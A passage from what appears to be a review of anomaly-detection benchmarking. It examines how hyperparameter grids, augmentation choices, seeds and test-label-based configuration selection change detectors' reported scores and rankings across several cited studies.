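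Polluted training data lowered all four means. The mean fell least for RDA, which is designed to separate anomalies from the rest of the training data. The spread doubled for DeepSVDD and shrank for GANomaly, so pollution doesn't always make a detector more sensitive to its configuration.

Ding and colleagues had a reason to look for sensitivity to hyperparameters, since the same paper proposes ROBOD, an ensemble that avoids choosing a configuration. They also warned against using these results to compare the detectors with each other.

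### Are published scores better than a typical configuration?

Some datasets matched those in the detectors' original papers closely enough to compare scores. For these, the last column gives the difference between the published score, obtained with recommended settings, and the mean over the grid, measured in standard deviations of the sweep.

| Detector and task | Published | Sweep mean | Standard deviation | Difference |
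|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDD, fours normal | 0.949 | 0.924 | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| DeepSVDD, fives normal | 0.885 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.8 |
| DeepSVDD, automobiles normal | 0.659 | 0.605 | 0.024 | 2.3 |
| GANomaly, fours anomalous | 0.795 | 0.668 | 0.105 | 1.2 |
| RandNet, Cardio | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.045 | 0.8 |
| RandNet, Thyroid | 0.904 | 0.822 | 0.026 | 3.2 |

The automobiles come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the last two datasets are medical tables. All six published scores are above the mean. Ding and colleagues call the recommended settings "arguably optimistic" and ask the inventors to be more open about how they chose them.

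The differences show that someone who picks at random from these grids should expect less than the published score, but not how the inventors found their settings. Suppose half the configurations in DeepSVDD's automobile sweep used a learning rate that any experienced user would reject, and averaged 0.55, while the other half averaged 0.66. The overall mean would be 0.605, but an experienced user could still publish 0.66 without ever seeing a test label. The inventors could also have reached 0.66 by trying dozens of configurations on the test set and keeping a good one.

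RandNet's result on Thyroid is the furthest above the mean, and if the scores were roughly normal, it would be at or near the top of all 192 configurations. Yet Ding and colleagues list RandNet's settings as fixed, unlike those of DeepSVDD and GANomaly, whose inventors used test data. How far a result is above the mean is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone used the test labels.

Different code or data preparation could also explain part of a difference in scores. This is unlikely for RandNet. Its inventors could not share their code, so Ding and colleagues found another implementation and confirmed that, with the recommended settings, it gave scores similar to the published ones on all eight original datasets. For the other two detectors, they compared a published score with scores from a new sweep, so these causes are harder to rule out.

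A defender of recommended settings could add that people use the recommended configuration instead of picking one at random from a grid, and that it performs roughly as reported on the original dataset. But a new user needs to know whether it also works on her data. Finding out would require running the recommended configuration on datasets that weren't used to choose it, because a sweep on the original datasets can't show how well it works elsewhere.

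### When the augmentation is a setting too

Some choices look like part of the method and never appear in a list of hyperparameters. One is the choice of augmentation in self-supervised detection, where researchers alter normal images, such as by rotating them or blanking out a patch, and train the detector using the altered images as artificial anomalies. In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) argued that researchers should treat the choice of augmentation like any other hyperparameter.

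They tested 13 augmentations with three detectors. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore the original image from the altered one. DeepSAD pulls normal images towards a centre, as DeepSVDD does, and also pushes altered images away from it. The third detector, an augmentation predictor, learns to guess which alteration it is looking at, and gives a high score to images on which it guesses badly. Of the 420 tasks, 360 took one class of image as normal and another as anomalous. In the other 60, Yoo and colleagues manufactured the anomalies themselves, by blanking patches, turning images upside down or inverting their colours. That let them control how closely the training alteration matched the anomalies. The denoising autoencoder had these AUROCs on CIFAR-10 images:

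| Augmentation in training | Blanked patches | Flipped images | Inverted colours | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank a patch (CutOut) | 0.974 | 0.593 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| Flip | 0.771 | 0.865 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| Invert colours | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.970 | 0.690 |
| Rotate, flip and shift (GEOM) | 0.813 | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.621 |

In the first three columns, the best augmentation is always the one that made the anomalies. These are extreme cases, since real anomalies rarely come from the function used in training. In the last column, where the right match is unknown, the differences are smaller for this detector but still large for the augmentation predictor, which scores 0.505 with CutOut and 0.863 with GEOM.

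An augmentation that doesn't match the anomalies can be worse than none. When the anomalies were blanked patches, the three augmentations that alter a small part of the image improved on a plain autoencoder, but nine of the other ten made it significantly worse. Even the right kind of augmentation can fail if its strength is wrong. The blanked patches in the anomalies were on average 19% as wide as the image. Training with patches 10% to 40% as wide as the image helped, 50% made no clear difference, and 60% or more did harm.

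Yoo and colleagues then repeated the 360 class-against-class tasks with 16 configurations of the denoising autoencoder's other settings, such as the number of epochs and the weight decay. The ranking of the augmentations hardly changed. This suggests that the choice of augmentation matters independently of those settings, although they tried only two values for each of four settings.

The paper's title also describes the field's self-supervision as "cherry-picked", based on evidence from earlier publications. In 2018, Golan and El-Yaniv found that geometric alterations such as rotation worked best when the anomalies were a different kind of object. In 2021, Li, Sohn and colleagues tested on small industrial defects. Rotation averaged 73.1 AUROC points, while their own CutPaste, which moves a patch within the image, averaged 90.9. Choubo Ding, Pang and Shen tried several sources of artificial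 anomalies and used CutMix, the best in their experiment, when comparing with other methods, except on three medical datasets, where they used images from another medical dataset. Groups led by Hendrycks and by Liznerski trained on outside images as stand-ins for anomalies and changed the outside collection depending on the test set. For CIFAR-10 they used a collection that contains CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet they used a larger version of ImageNet.

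This evidence shows that authors changed the setting between datasets and that such changes can raise scores considerably. It is weaker evidence of why they made the changes. A factory that has seen scratched parts before knows its defects are small, and can choose CutPaste without any labels. Yoo and colleagues accept that an augmentation can reflect this kind of knowledge of known anomalies. Their criticism applies when researchers promise to find unknown anomalies but pick the augmentation to suit the ones in the test set. The CutMix case fits this criticism best, because the choice coincided with the best result.

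### A layer that can reverse a finding

More recent work shows that the choice of configuration can change a scientific conclusion as well as a score. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that differ from a model's training data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers of images such as photographs of skin lesions. Some photographs contain ink marks, which were absent from the training data. They found that, contrary to what one would expect, most detectors flag ink more easily when its colour resembles that of the lesions, so red ink is easier to detect than black, purple or green ink.

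The study covered 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations with 25 seeds. One method, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's features, as computed by the classifier, are from those of the training images. It gives less weight to distance in directions where the training features vary a lot. A network computes features at every layer, so the user has to choose a layer, and the smallest network in the study had 66 to choose from.

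The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of about 0.77 for red ink and 0.64 for the other colours, using the best layer for each group. Red ink was easier to detect at most layers, but at some it was as hard to detect as purple or black, or harder. Anthony and colleagues point out that someone who had looked at only one of those layers would have missed the effect.

Their remedy was to search widely and report the best configuration separately for each type of artefact. But a user must pick one layer before knowing what colour of ink will turn up. The best of 66 layers can also gain more from luck on red ink than on black, because the dataset has only 22 images with red ink alone, against 839 with black. With 6,316 normal images, the formula from the previous section gives a random detector a standard deviation of 0.062 for 22 anomalies and 0.011 for 839. Averaging over 25 seeds doesn't help,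 since the 22 images stay the same.

Other results make it unlikely that luck explains the whole effect. For coloured reference charts, with roughly a thousand images in each group, the best Mahalanobis scores were 0.967 for colours similar to the lesions and 0.954 for the rest. When the researchers recoloured the charts artificially, the scores were 0.961 and 0.938. Similar colours scored higher in both cases, as they did for ink, but the difference was far smaller.

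### One shared setting or the best for each dataset

Another measure of sensitivity is the gap between a detector's score with the best single configuration for all datasets and its score with the best configuration for each dataset. Both choices use test labels. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* reports this gap for 47 tabular datasets, with ten runs of every configuration. Alongside familiar detectors, the table below includes three others. GOAD learns to tell apart many transformations of the data, a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal points, and NF-SLT estimates how probable each point is under a model of the normal data.

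| Detector | What varied | Configurations | Shared setting | Best per dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAD | number of transformations, two layer sizes | 27 | 0.609 | 0.721 | 0.112 |
| DeepSVDD | learning rate, layer size | 9 | 0.769 | 0.805 | 0.037 |
| LOF | number of neighbours, 1 to 20 | 5 | 0.817 | 0.845 | 0.028 |
| NF-SLT | learning rate, layer size, number of layers | 27 | 0.858 | 0.869 | 0.012 |
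| One-class support vector machine | type of boundary function | 2 | 0.656 | 0.665 | 0.009 |
| Isolation forest | number of trees, 30 to 400 | 5 | 0.801 | 0.804 | 0.002 |

GOAD gains almost ten times as much as NF-SLT from tuning over the same number of configurations, so grid size can't explain the difference. A paper that tuned GOAD on each dataset would report very different scores from one that used a single setting throughout.

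There is more reason to doubt the small gains, because the grids left out settings that might matter. Tuning barely changed isolation forest's scores, but only the number of trees varied, and adding trees mainly makes the average more stable. Soenen and colleagues used a much larger grid that also varied settings controlling the data available to each tree. For LOF, the best shared value was 20 neighbours, the largest in the grid. Larger values might do better still on some datasets, in which case 0.028 underestimates the gain. Most of the deep detectors trained for a fixed 200 epochs, so the results don't show the effect of stopping earlier or later.

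The gain can also understate sensitivity, because it is measured from a configuration that already performs well. If a detector worked well with one configuration on every dataset and failed with all the others, its gain would be zero, yet a user who didn't know the good configuration would find it very sensitive. Choosing the maximum on each dataset has the opposite effect, inflating the gain somewhat because some scores are highest partly by chance.

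### How the grid affects measured sensitivity

Sensitivity describes a detector together with the range of settings someone tried. If a researcher adds values that make the detector fail, the spread grows, and if she keeps only values known to work, it shrinks. The autoencoder in the study by Ding and colleagues is a good example, because they ran it on polluted MNIST-4 with more than one grid. The main sweep used two to four encoder layers. A second grid went up to six layers, used finer steps for how fast the layers narrow, and added dropout and weight decay. They then changed one part of the second grid at a time:

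| Grid for the autoencoder | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Main sweep, 81 configurations | 0.857 | 0.030 |
| Second grid | 0.814 | 0.094 |
| Second grid, only 2 to 4 layers | 0.851 | 0.060 |
| Second grid, 6 to 9 layers instead | 0.751 | 0.071 |
| Second grid, stronger weight decay | 0.779 | 0.038 |
| Second grid, only layers that narrow slowly | 0.786 | 0.134 |

For the same kind of detector on the same task, the standard deviation is 0.030 in one row and 0.134 in another. A reader could therefore conclude that tuning hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on which grid they saw.

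A narrower grid doesn't always give a smaller spread. The last row uses only three of the second grid's eight values for how fast the layers narrow, yet it has the largest standard deviation. Apparently those three values interact badly with some of the other settings, and dropping the other five removes many of the good configurations. Stronger weight decay makes the results consistent but lowers the mean, so a low spread may only mean that a detector is equally mediocre in every configuration.

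This also makes the spreads of different detectors hard to compare. One penalty in RDA varied by a factor of 10,000 across the grid, yet RDA's scores had a standard deviation of 0.024 on clean data. GANomaly's scores had a standard deviation of 0.166 over much narrower ranges. This comparison is still informative because the detector with the wider range varied less. If GANomaly had had the wider range, nobody could tell whether its larger spread came from the detector or the grid. The widths of the ranges are also hard to compare, since a tenfold change in a learning rate and a tenfold change in a penalty can have very different effects.

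Part of what looks like sensitivity to a hyperparameter such as the learning rate may be sensitivity to when training stops. In *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with many configurations on a dataset of spoken vowels, using training data that included anomalies. AUROC varied considerably between configurations at the end of training, but much less at each run's best moment. They attribute this to configurations learning at different speeds, so that a fixed stopping point comes too late for some and too early for others. However, finding the best moment requires labels, and the best score from hundreds of checkpoints would vary less between runs than the last score even if the checkpoints differed only by chance.

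### Seeds and configurations

A configuration also gives different scores when someone runs it again with another seed. Ding and colleagues report how much the mean of a whole sweep changed over their three seeds, and the changes look tiny: a standard deviation of 0.0002 for DeepSVDD on clean MNIST-4 and 0.005 for GANomaly. These figures don't describe a single run, because most of the seed noise cancels out in a mean over hundreds of configurations. If the seed affects each of n configurations independently with standard deviation s, the sweep mean varies with standard deviation s/√n. Turning this around gives a rough estimate of s:

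$$s\approx\sqrt{n}\cdot \mathrm{sd}(\text{sweep mean})$$

| Detector on MNIST-4 | Spread within one sweep | Spread of the sweep mean over seeds | Estimated s for one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, polluted | 0.030 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| RDA, polluted | 0.037 | 0.0006 | 0.011 |
| DeepSVDD, clean | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| DeepSVDD, polluted | 0.042 | 0.0010 | 0.029 |
| GANomaly, clean | 0.166 | 0.0051 | 0.065 |
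| GANomaly, polluted | 0.103 | 0.0032 | 0.041 |

With only three seeds, these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They would also be too high if a seed tended to help or hurt all configurations together. One check is the original DeepSVDD paper, which reports a standard deviation of 0.008 over repeated runs on clean MNIST-4, close to the estimate of 0.006.

In every row, the seed matters less than the configuration or about as much. Each configuration ran once per sweep, so the spread within a sweep includes the seed noise. For the autoencoder and RDA, the noise is a small part of that spread. For DeepSVDD on polluted data, it may be about half of the variance, so some of the configurations that look good there just had a good seed. GANomaly's seed noise is large in absolute terms, but a bad seed can't plausibly explain its worst clean configuration, which is 0.61 below the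 mean, more than nine times the estimated s.

The relative size of the seed and configuration effects also depends on the dataset. For DeepSVDD with fives as the normal digit, the published standard deviation over runs is 0.009 and the spread over configurations is 0.037. For automobiles, the figures are 0.021 and 0.024, so changing the seed can move the score almost as much as changing the settings.

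Papers often print the variation between reruns of the same configuration next to their scores, as in 0.885 ± 0.009, and readers may take it for the uncertainty of the result. The variation between configurations in the grid is about four times as large. Anthony and colleagues give 95% intervals of about ±0.01 for the Mahalanobis score on ink that doesn't match the lesions, but these intervals are based on 25 seeds at the best layer and don't include variation between layers.

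## Does the ranking of detectors depend on how configurations are chosen?

In the comparison on 47 tabular datasets, tuning on each dataset raised GOAD's score far more than isolation forest's, so the order of detectors in a published table may well depend on the selection rule. Soenen and colleagues tested this by running the same comparison under each of their four rules.

### One comparison under four rules

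The comparison covered six detectors, namely isolation forest, LOF, the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), the k-nearest-neighbours detector (kNN), HBOS and CBLOF. kNN scores a point by its distance to its neighbours. HBOS builds a histogram of each feature and gives high scores to points in sparsely filled bins. CBLOF clusters the data and measures how far each point lies from the large clusters. The 16 datasets had between 100 and 49,534 points, of which 0.4% to 18.7% were anomalies.

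In each run, Soenen and colleagues set aside a test set and drew a small labelled validation set from the remaining points. The validation set had at least one anomaly and roughly the same share of anomalies as the whole dataset. All six detectors got the same two sets. The study scored every rule by AUROC on the test set, so the columns below are comparable. The figures are averages over ten runs, each with new sets. The average rank, in brackets, would be 1 for a detector that came first on every dataset.

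| Detector | Configurations | Test-selected | Best single configuration | Default | Validation-selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 1,200 | 0.88 (2.72) | 0.84 (2.75) | 0.82 (2.66) | 0.85 (2.44) |
| CBLOF | 4,320 | 0.87 (3.03) | 0.83 (3.25) | 0.80 (3.22) | 0.80 (3.94) |
| One-class SVM | 750 | 0.88 (3.28) | 0.80 (4.16) | 0.77 (4.28) | 0.75 (4.75) |
| LOF | 149 | 0.87 (3.50) | 0.81 (3.59) | 0.77 (4.12) | 0.82 (3.81) |
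| kNN | 149 | 0.86 (3.88) | 0.83 (3.34) | 0.82 (2.91) | 0.84 (2.50) |
| HBOS | 20 | 0.83 (4.59) | 0.80 (3.91) | 0.80 (3.81) | 0.81 (3.56) |

Isolation forest has the best average rank under every rule. The one-class SVM has the same AUROC under test selection, 0.88, but the worst average rank under the other three rules. Its AUROC drops to 0.75 when its configuration is chosen on a validation set. CBLOF falls from second to fifth, and kNN rises from fifth to second. The detectors' AUROCs are also closer together under test selection (0.83 to 0.88) than under validation selection (0.75 to 0.85).

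Under test selection, the detectors rank almost in order of grid size. The three with the most configurations take the first three places, and HBOS, with only 20, comes last. This is the expected pattern if taking the maximum favors detectors with more configurations. It isn't proof, because isolation forest also leads with a single default configuration, and HBOS may have little to gain from tuning.

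Choosing configurations on the test set raised AUROC by 8.6% on average over the defaults, with the largest gains for the one-class SVM (14.7%) and LOF (13.0%). Choosing them on a validation set achieved about half of the possible gain for LOF, isolation forest, kNN and HBOS, but the one-class SVM and CBLOF did slightly worse on average than with their defaults. Since LOF and the one-class SVM had similar possible gains, a user can't tell from a large gap between default and best performance whether tuning will help.

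### How many labels does tuning need?

Soenen and colleagues repeated the experiment with validation sets of different sizes. For HBOS, isolation forest, LOF and kNN, 50 labelled points were enough to do about as well as the best single configuration. CBLOF and the one-class SVM needed 250. Averaged over the six detectors, 100 points were enough to beat the defaults consistently, and they recommend this size. Some validation sets were smaller than these stated sizes, because each was capped at a quarter of its dataset. Seven of the 16 datasets have fewer than 400 points, so their validation sets never reached 100.

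The paper also derives a minimum size from the spread of a random detector's AUROC. Let V be the number of labelled points, γ the share of anomalies among them, and s the AUROC that a typical detector reaches on the dataset. The validation set is large enough if a random detector's AUROC, U, would reach s with a probability of at most p:

$$P(U\ge s)\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\tfrac12}{\sigma}\right)\le p$$

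Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation given earlier for a random detector, with γV anomalies and (1 − γ)V normal points. With s = 0.8 and p = 0.05, the formula requires 54 points if 5% are anomalies and 255 if 1% are. Both sets contain two or three anomalies, so the formula in effect sets a minimum number of anomalies. Lowering p to 0.01 raises that minimum to about five. The normal approximation is crude for such small numbers.

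The criterion also ensures only that the validation set can distinguish a fairly good detector from a guess, but tuning has to distinguish good configurations from slightly better ones. With three labelled anomalies, one that happens to be hard to detect can determine which configuration is chosen.

Validation performance is a much better guide to test performance for some detectors than for others. For each dataset, Soenen and colleagues compared the chosen configuration's AUROC on the validation set with its AUROC on the test set, averaging each over the ten repetitions. The mean absolute difference was 0.033 for HBOS, 0.041 for kNN, 0.061 for isolation forest, 0.079 for LOF, 0.109 for CBLOF and 0.164 for the one-class SVM. Some settings of CBLOF and the one-class SVM perform very well on a few labelled points but poorly on the rest of the data.

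The number of configurations can't be the whole reason, since isolation forest has more of them than the one-class SVM and a much smaller difference. The range of values may matter more. One setting of the one-class SVM controls how close two points must be to count as similar, and the grid varied it from 0.001 to 10,000. At the upper end, the detector treats points only 0.03 apart as almost entirely dissimilar. A grid with so many extreme values creates many chances to pick a bad one when the validation set is small. A narrower grid might therefore make the one-class SVM easier to tune, although Soenen and colleagues note that an earlier study also found its settings hard to optimise.

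### What happens when labelled anomalies run short

The same problem can reverse a comparison between whole families of detectors. In *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018) compared kNN and isolation forest with four neural networks on 35 tabular datasets. The networks were a plain autoencoder; a variational autoencoder (VAE), which can also generate new data; a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake data while another learns to recognise it; and a feature-matching GAN (fmGAN), a variant designed to train more stably.

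All six detectors trained on normal points only. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl then chose configurations in four ways, using less and less label information: by AUROC on the test set, by AUROC on the training set with some labelled anomalies added, and by the share of true anomalies among the 5% or the 1% of points with the highest anomaly scores in that enlarged training set. The last two imitate an analyst who checks only the most suspicious points. In all four cases, they ranked the detectors by the chosen configuration's AUROC on the test set. The table gives average ranks, with the maximum number of configurations in brackets.

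| Labels used for selection | kNN (5) | Isolation forest (2) | Autoencoder (15) | VAE (75) | GAN (90) | fmGAN (450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 3.94 | 5.63 | 3.47 | 2.07 | 3.90 | 1.99 |
| Whole training set | 3.13 | 4.61 | 3.63 | 2.84 | 4.46 | 2.33 |
| Top 5% of training set | 2.57 | 4.07 | 3.24 | 2.73 | 4.90 | 3.49 |
| Top 1% of training set | 2.14 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 4.97 | 4.30 |

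When configurations are chosen with test labels, fmGAN ranks first and kNN fifth, but the two swap places when the analyst checks only the top 1%. For six detectors on 35 datasets, the Nemenyi test, a standard test for average ranks, requires a difference of about 1.27 for significance at the 5% level. The two detectors differ by 1.95 in the first row and 2.16 in the last, so fmGAN is significantly better under the first rule and kNN under the second. A paper that used only one of these rules could have published either result with a valid significance test, depending on the rule.

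The same test requires a larger difference, about 1.89, for the 16 datasets of Soenen and colleagues. Under test selection, their first and last detectors are only 1.87 apart, so no detector is significantly better than another. Under validation selection, both isolation forest and kNN are significantly better than the one-class SVM.

Ranks always add up to the same total, so a detector's rank can improve just because others do worse. Isolation forest rises from 5.63 to 3.53 because the other detectors do worse with fewer labels. It has only two configurations, so it can hardly have improved itself. The VAE has 75 configurations and stays between 2.07 and 2.93, so a large grid doesn't always make a detector depend on labels. The experiment may also overstate how well detectors with many configurations do in the last two rows, because each configuration can put different points at the top.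 An analyst might have to check up to 450 lists for fmGAN and only five for kNN.

Because the grids were unequal, it is unclear whether fmGAN's lead with test labels came from the method or from its 450 attempts. The follow-up study, *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020), was better controlled. It drew 100 random configurations for every detector on each dataset and varied the number of anomalies in the validation set from none to half of those available. The researchers trained more than 1.3 million models on 40 tabular datasets and several image collections. They again identified the number of validation anomalies as one of the main reasons different studies find different winners, and the type of data was another. Using a different performance measure or a more sophisticated search method made no significant difference to the comparison.

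Results without validation anomalies are harder to interpret because the two families of detectors used different rules for choosing configurations. Classical detectors used default settings from the literature. Deep detectors have no universal defaults, so *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* kept the configuration that gave the lowest anomaly scores to normal validation points. This rule makes sense for models that estimate probabilities, but it can also favor an autoencoder that rebuilds everything well and therefore gives anomalies low scores too. If the deep detectors do worse in this setting, the selection rule may be at fault. The classical defaults may also have an advantage, since the researchers suspect that many recommended values suit the datasets on which the detectors' inventors tested them.

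### Winners by mean and by maximum

Some benchmarks avoid choosing a configuration and report the average over many. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *BOND*, compared 14 detectors that look for unusual nodes in a graph, such as spammers in a social network. They ran each detector 20 times, drawing settings at random from a common grid, and published the mean, the standard deviation and the maximum. The mean estimates what a user without labels gets from a random choice, and the maximum is a test-selected score. Because both come from the same runs, a reader can see exactly what a change of rule does. These are the detectors with the highest AUROCs:

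| Graph | Anomalies | Best by mean | Best by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 138 | AnomalyDAE, 0.834 | DONE, 0.879 |
| Amazon | 694 | AdONE, 0.866 | DONE, 0.937 |
| Flickr | 4,414 | DONE, 0.847 | DONE and AdONE, 0.890 |
| Weibo | 868 | Radar and ANOMALOUS, 0.989 | Radar and ANOMALOUS, 0.990 |
| Reddit | 366 | LOF, 0.572 | ANOMALOUS, 0.604 |
| Disney | 6 | Isolation forest, 0.576 | Autoencoder, 0.641 |
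| Books | 28 | AnomalyDAE, 0.622 | AnomalyDAE, 0.732 |
| Enron | 5 | Radar and ANOMALOUS, 0.808 | DOMINANT, 0.850 |
| DGraph | 15,509 | Isolation forest, 0.609 | Isolation forest, 0.620 |

When detectors are ranked by their best run rather than their mean AUROC, the winner changes on five of the nine graphs: Cora, Amazon, Reddit, Disney and Enron. With average precision (a version of AUPRC) instead of AUROC, the winner also changes on five graphs, with Flickr in place of Cora. On Flickr, the clustering method SCAN has a lower mean average precision than DOMINANT (0.246 against 0.286), but its standard deviation is 0.206 and its best run reaches 0.504, against 0.364 for DOMINANT.

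The results on Enron resemble those of the invented detectors A and B. Radar's score rounded to 0.808 in every run. DOMINANT averaged 0.731 with a standard deviation of 0.089, and its best run reached 0.850. Radar is the better choice there for a user without labels, but DOMINANT would rank first in a paper that reported maxima. Liu and colleagues observe that detectors with a higher standard deviation generally also have a larger gap between their mean and maximum scores.

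The normal curve overstates the best score. DOMINANT's AUROC on Weibo has a mean of 0.850 and a standard deviation of 0.146, so a normal curve would put the expected best of 20 runs at 1.12, above the maximum possible AUROC of 1. The best run actually scored 0.925. Most of the spread must therefore come from runs that failed.

Several of the five changes are weak evidence about the detectors. The Disney graph has only six anomalies among 124 nodes, so the best of 20 independent random guesses would have an expected AUROC of about 0.73, higher than the winning detector's 0.641. Enron has only five anomalies. On Reddit, LOF's best result equaled its mean because the common grid contained no settings for LOF, so all 20 runs gave the same result. Cora and Amazon are better evidence because they have more anomalies, although those anomalies are artificial.

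The winners on Weibo and DGraph stay the same whether detectors are ranked by their mean or maximum result. On Weibo, Radar and ANOMALOUS lead by about 0.06 even when every detector's best run is used, so the choice would not matter. On DGraph, isolation forest had only three competitors because the other ten detectors ran out of memory or time.

### Do five configurations explain why deep detectors do badly?

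*MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, also reports averages and uses them to explain why deep detectors lag behind. It tests 14 detectors on 2,446 tabular datasets, 1,646 real and 800 synthetic. Seven detectors are classical, four are deep and three are foundation models, which are networks that learn from many datasets in advance and can then score a new one without further training. The study ran the full grid of 4 to 48 configurations for each classical detector, and five configurations for each deep detector, drawn at random from grids of 72 to 288.

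The foundation model OutFormer and EGMM, a classical ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, have the best average ranks by AUPRC, at 4.84 and 4.88. The deep detectors have average ranks of 6.78 (DTE-C), 7.89 (ICL), 11.17 (GOAD) and 11.44 (NPT-AD). The paper attributes their poor ranks largely to their sensitivity to hyperparameters.

Whether five configurations are enough depends on the claim. They may well be enough to estimate a detector's average performance. If new configurations are drawn for each dataset, lucky and unlucky draws largely average out over more than two thousand datasets. If the same five are used for every dataset, adding datasets doesn't help, and an unlucky draw would lower a detector's results overall.

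The claim that the deep detectors are sensitive also has reasonable support. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues measured sensitivity by the interquartile range, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of a detector's scores. They argue that more configurations would reveal more variation, and a calculation supports this for the interquartile range. With five scores, the usual method takes the second lowest and second highest as the quartiles. For normally distributed scores, these are on average 0.99 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.35 for the full distribution, so five configurations tend to understate the spread.

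But sensitivity explains a low average only if other configurations do much better. A detector that is mediocre with every setting also has a low average. Separating the two explanations requires each detector's best or tuned score, and the benchmark reports neither. Five draws are also too few to find the best settings reliably, since they have only a 23% chance of including one from the top 5% of a grid.

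The comparison on 47 datasets provides evidence against sensitivity to hyperparameters as the main cause of GOAD's low scores. Even with the best configuration for each dataset, GOAD scored well below isolation forest with one configuration for all of them. The results for DTE-C and ICL need little explanation, because both have better average ranks than isolation forest, CBLOF and the one-class SVM.

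Averaging is also not fully neutral, because the average depends on the values in the grid. A third of GOAD's configurations, for example, trained for a single epoch, which an experienced user might never try. Each foundation model, by contrast, ran only in the form its developers had chosen, and OutFormer comes from some of the same researchers as the benchmark. The comparison is fair for a user without labels, who can run these models in that same form. It is weaker evidence about whether foundation models are better than well-configured deep detectors.

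Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues also give an example of how averaging can change a conclusion. On ADBench, an older collection of 57 datasets, they compared the foundation model FoMo-0D with DTE-NP, which ranks points by their average squared distance to their k nearest neighbours. With the recommended k = 5, DTE-NP had an average rank of 7.6 against 11.9 for FoMo-0D, a significant difference (p = 0.016). When they averaged DTE-NP's performance over several values of k and left FoMo-0D unchanged, DTE-NP's rank worsened to 9.1 and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.112). Averaging over k also worsened kNN's rank from 9.0 to 11.1, even though k is its only hyperparameter.

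### How often another detector comes first

Rankings can also change when researchers all use the same selection rule, because each may fix a different configuration or pick different datasets. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven detectors on the 690 public datasets of OddBench, the part of MacrOData with real faults, frauds and similar events. The detectors were kNN, LOF, isolation forest, HBOS, CBLOF, one based on principal component analysis, and a fast ensemble called SEAN.

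They varied the datasets, the metric, the hyperparameters and the seed, one at a time, with a random subset of 100 datasets as the usual benchmark. For the hyperparameters, they drew ten random values for each detector and combined them at random into 100 benchmark settings. Their measure of rank instability is

$$\sigma_{\text{rank}}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{algo}}\Big(\operatorname{std}_{\text{setting}}\big(\text{Rank}(\text{algo},\text{setting})\big)\Big)$$

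This measure is the standard deviation of each detector's rank across the benchmark settings, averaged over the detectors. For example, a detector ranked 3.0 in half of the settings and 3.6 in the other half would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

The instability was about 0.34 on a scale from one to seven, where the average ranks only ran from 3.37 for kNN to 4.88 for CBLOF. If the ranks of two detectors vary independently and normally with this standard deviation, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.48. A detector whose true average rank is 0.3 better would then rank below the other in about 27% of settings, compared with 2% if it were one full rank better.

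Five of the seven detectors came first in more than 10% of the settings. Klüttermann and colleagues conclude that at most eight random settings are enough to find one in which a competitive detector wins. Eight is better read as a typical number than as a guarantee, because a detector that wins 10% of settings has a 57% chance of winning at least one of eight. Still, a researcher could easily try eight settings without intending to cheat.

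Picking a favourable benchmark can put a good detector ahead of equally good ones, but it almost never put a weak one first, since HBOS came first in only one of 1,016 settings and CBLOF in none. CBLOF did, however, come second under test selection in the study by Soenen and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a detector can have a few excellent configurations for each dataset and still rarely do well with a random one. The two studies also used different datasets.

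Hyperparameters and the choice of datasets caused most of the instability. The metric mattered less, and the seed hardly at all. As more datasets were used, the total instability fell to roughly 0.2 at about 200 datasets, then levelled off. Adding datasets averages out the unusual ones, but it doesn't correct a detector's badly chosen settings, which stay the same on every dataset.

All seven detectors need little compute and have few hyperparameters. Klüttermann and colleagues expect deep detectors to be less stable, which is plausible given the sweeps in the previous section, but they didn't test any. Their 0.34 also leaves out the effect of tuning, because the configurations were drawn at random. It applies when researchers each fix an arbitrary setting, but not when one detector has the best of 450 configurations and another the best of five.

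### Which rankings survive a change of rule?

Six detectors form 15 pairs. In the study by Soenen and colleagues, seven pairs keep the same order of average ranks under all four rules, and five of those seven compare isolation forest with each of the other detectors. If test selection is excluded, 11 pairs keep their order, because the one-class SVM is last under the remaining rules. In the study by Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, seven pairs also keep their order from the first rule to the last. Seven of the eight pairs that change involve fmGAN or kNN, including the pair formed by those two.

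Rankings are least reliable when they include a detector that does very well with ideal settings but much worse with those a user would find. The one-class SVM, fmGAN and DOMINANT on the Enron graph are examples. Such a detector's results under test selection are a poor guide to its rank under any other selection rule. Large differences between detectors with stable scores are much more reliable, as with Radar and ANOMALOUS on Weibo.

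A ranking can hold under every selection rule and still change from one study to another. Isolation forest ranked first under all four rules on the 16 datasets of the 2021 study. In the results of Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, it has the worst average AUPRC rank of the seven classical detectors, behind kNN, LOF, CBLOF and the one-class SVM, which it had beaten in the earlier study. The later study also used another metric and clean training data, so the datasets may not be the only reason for the change.

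## How much do scores rise when test labels choose the stopping point?

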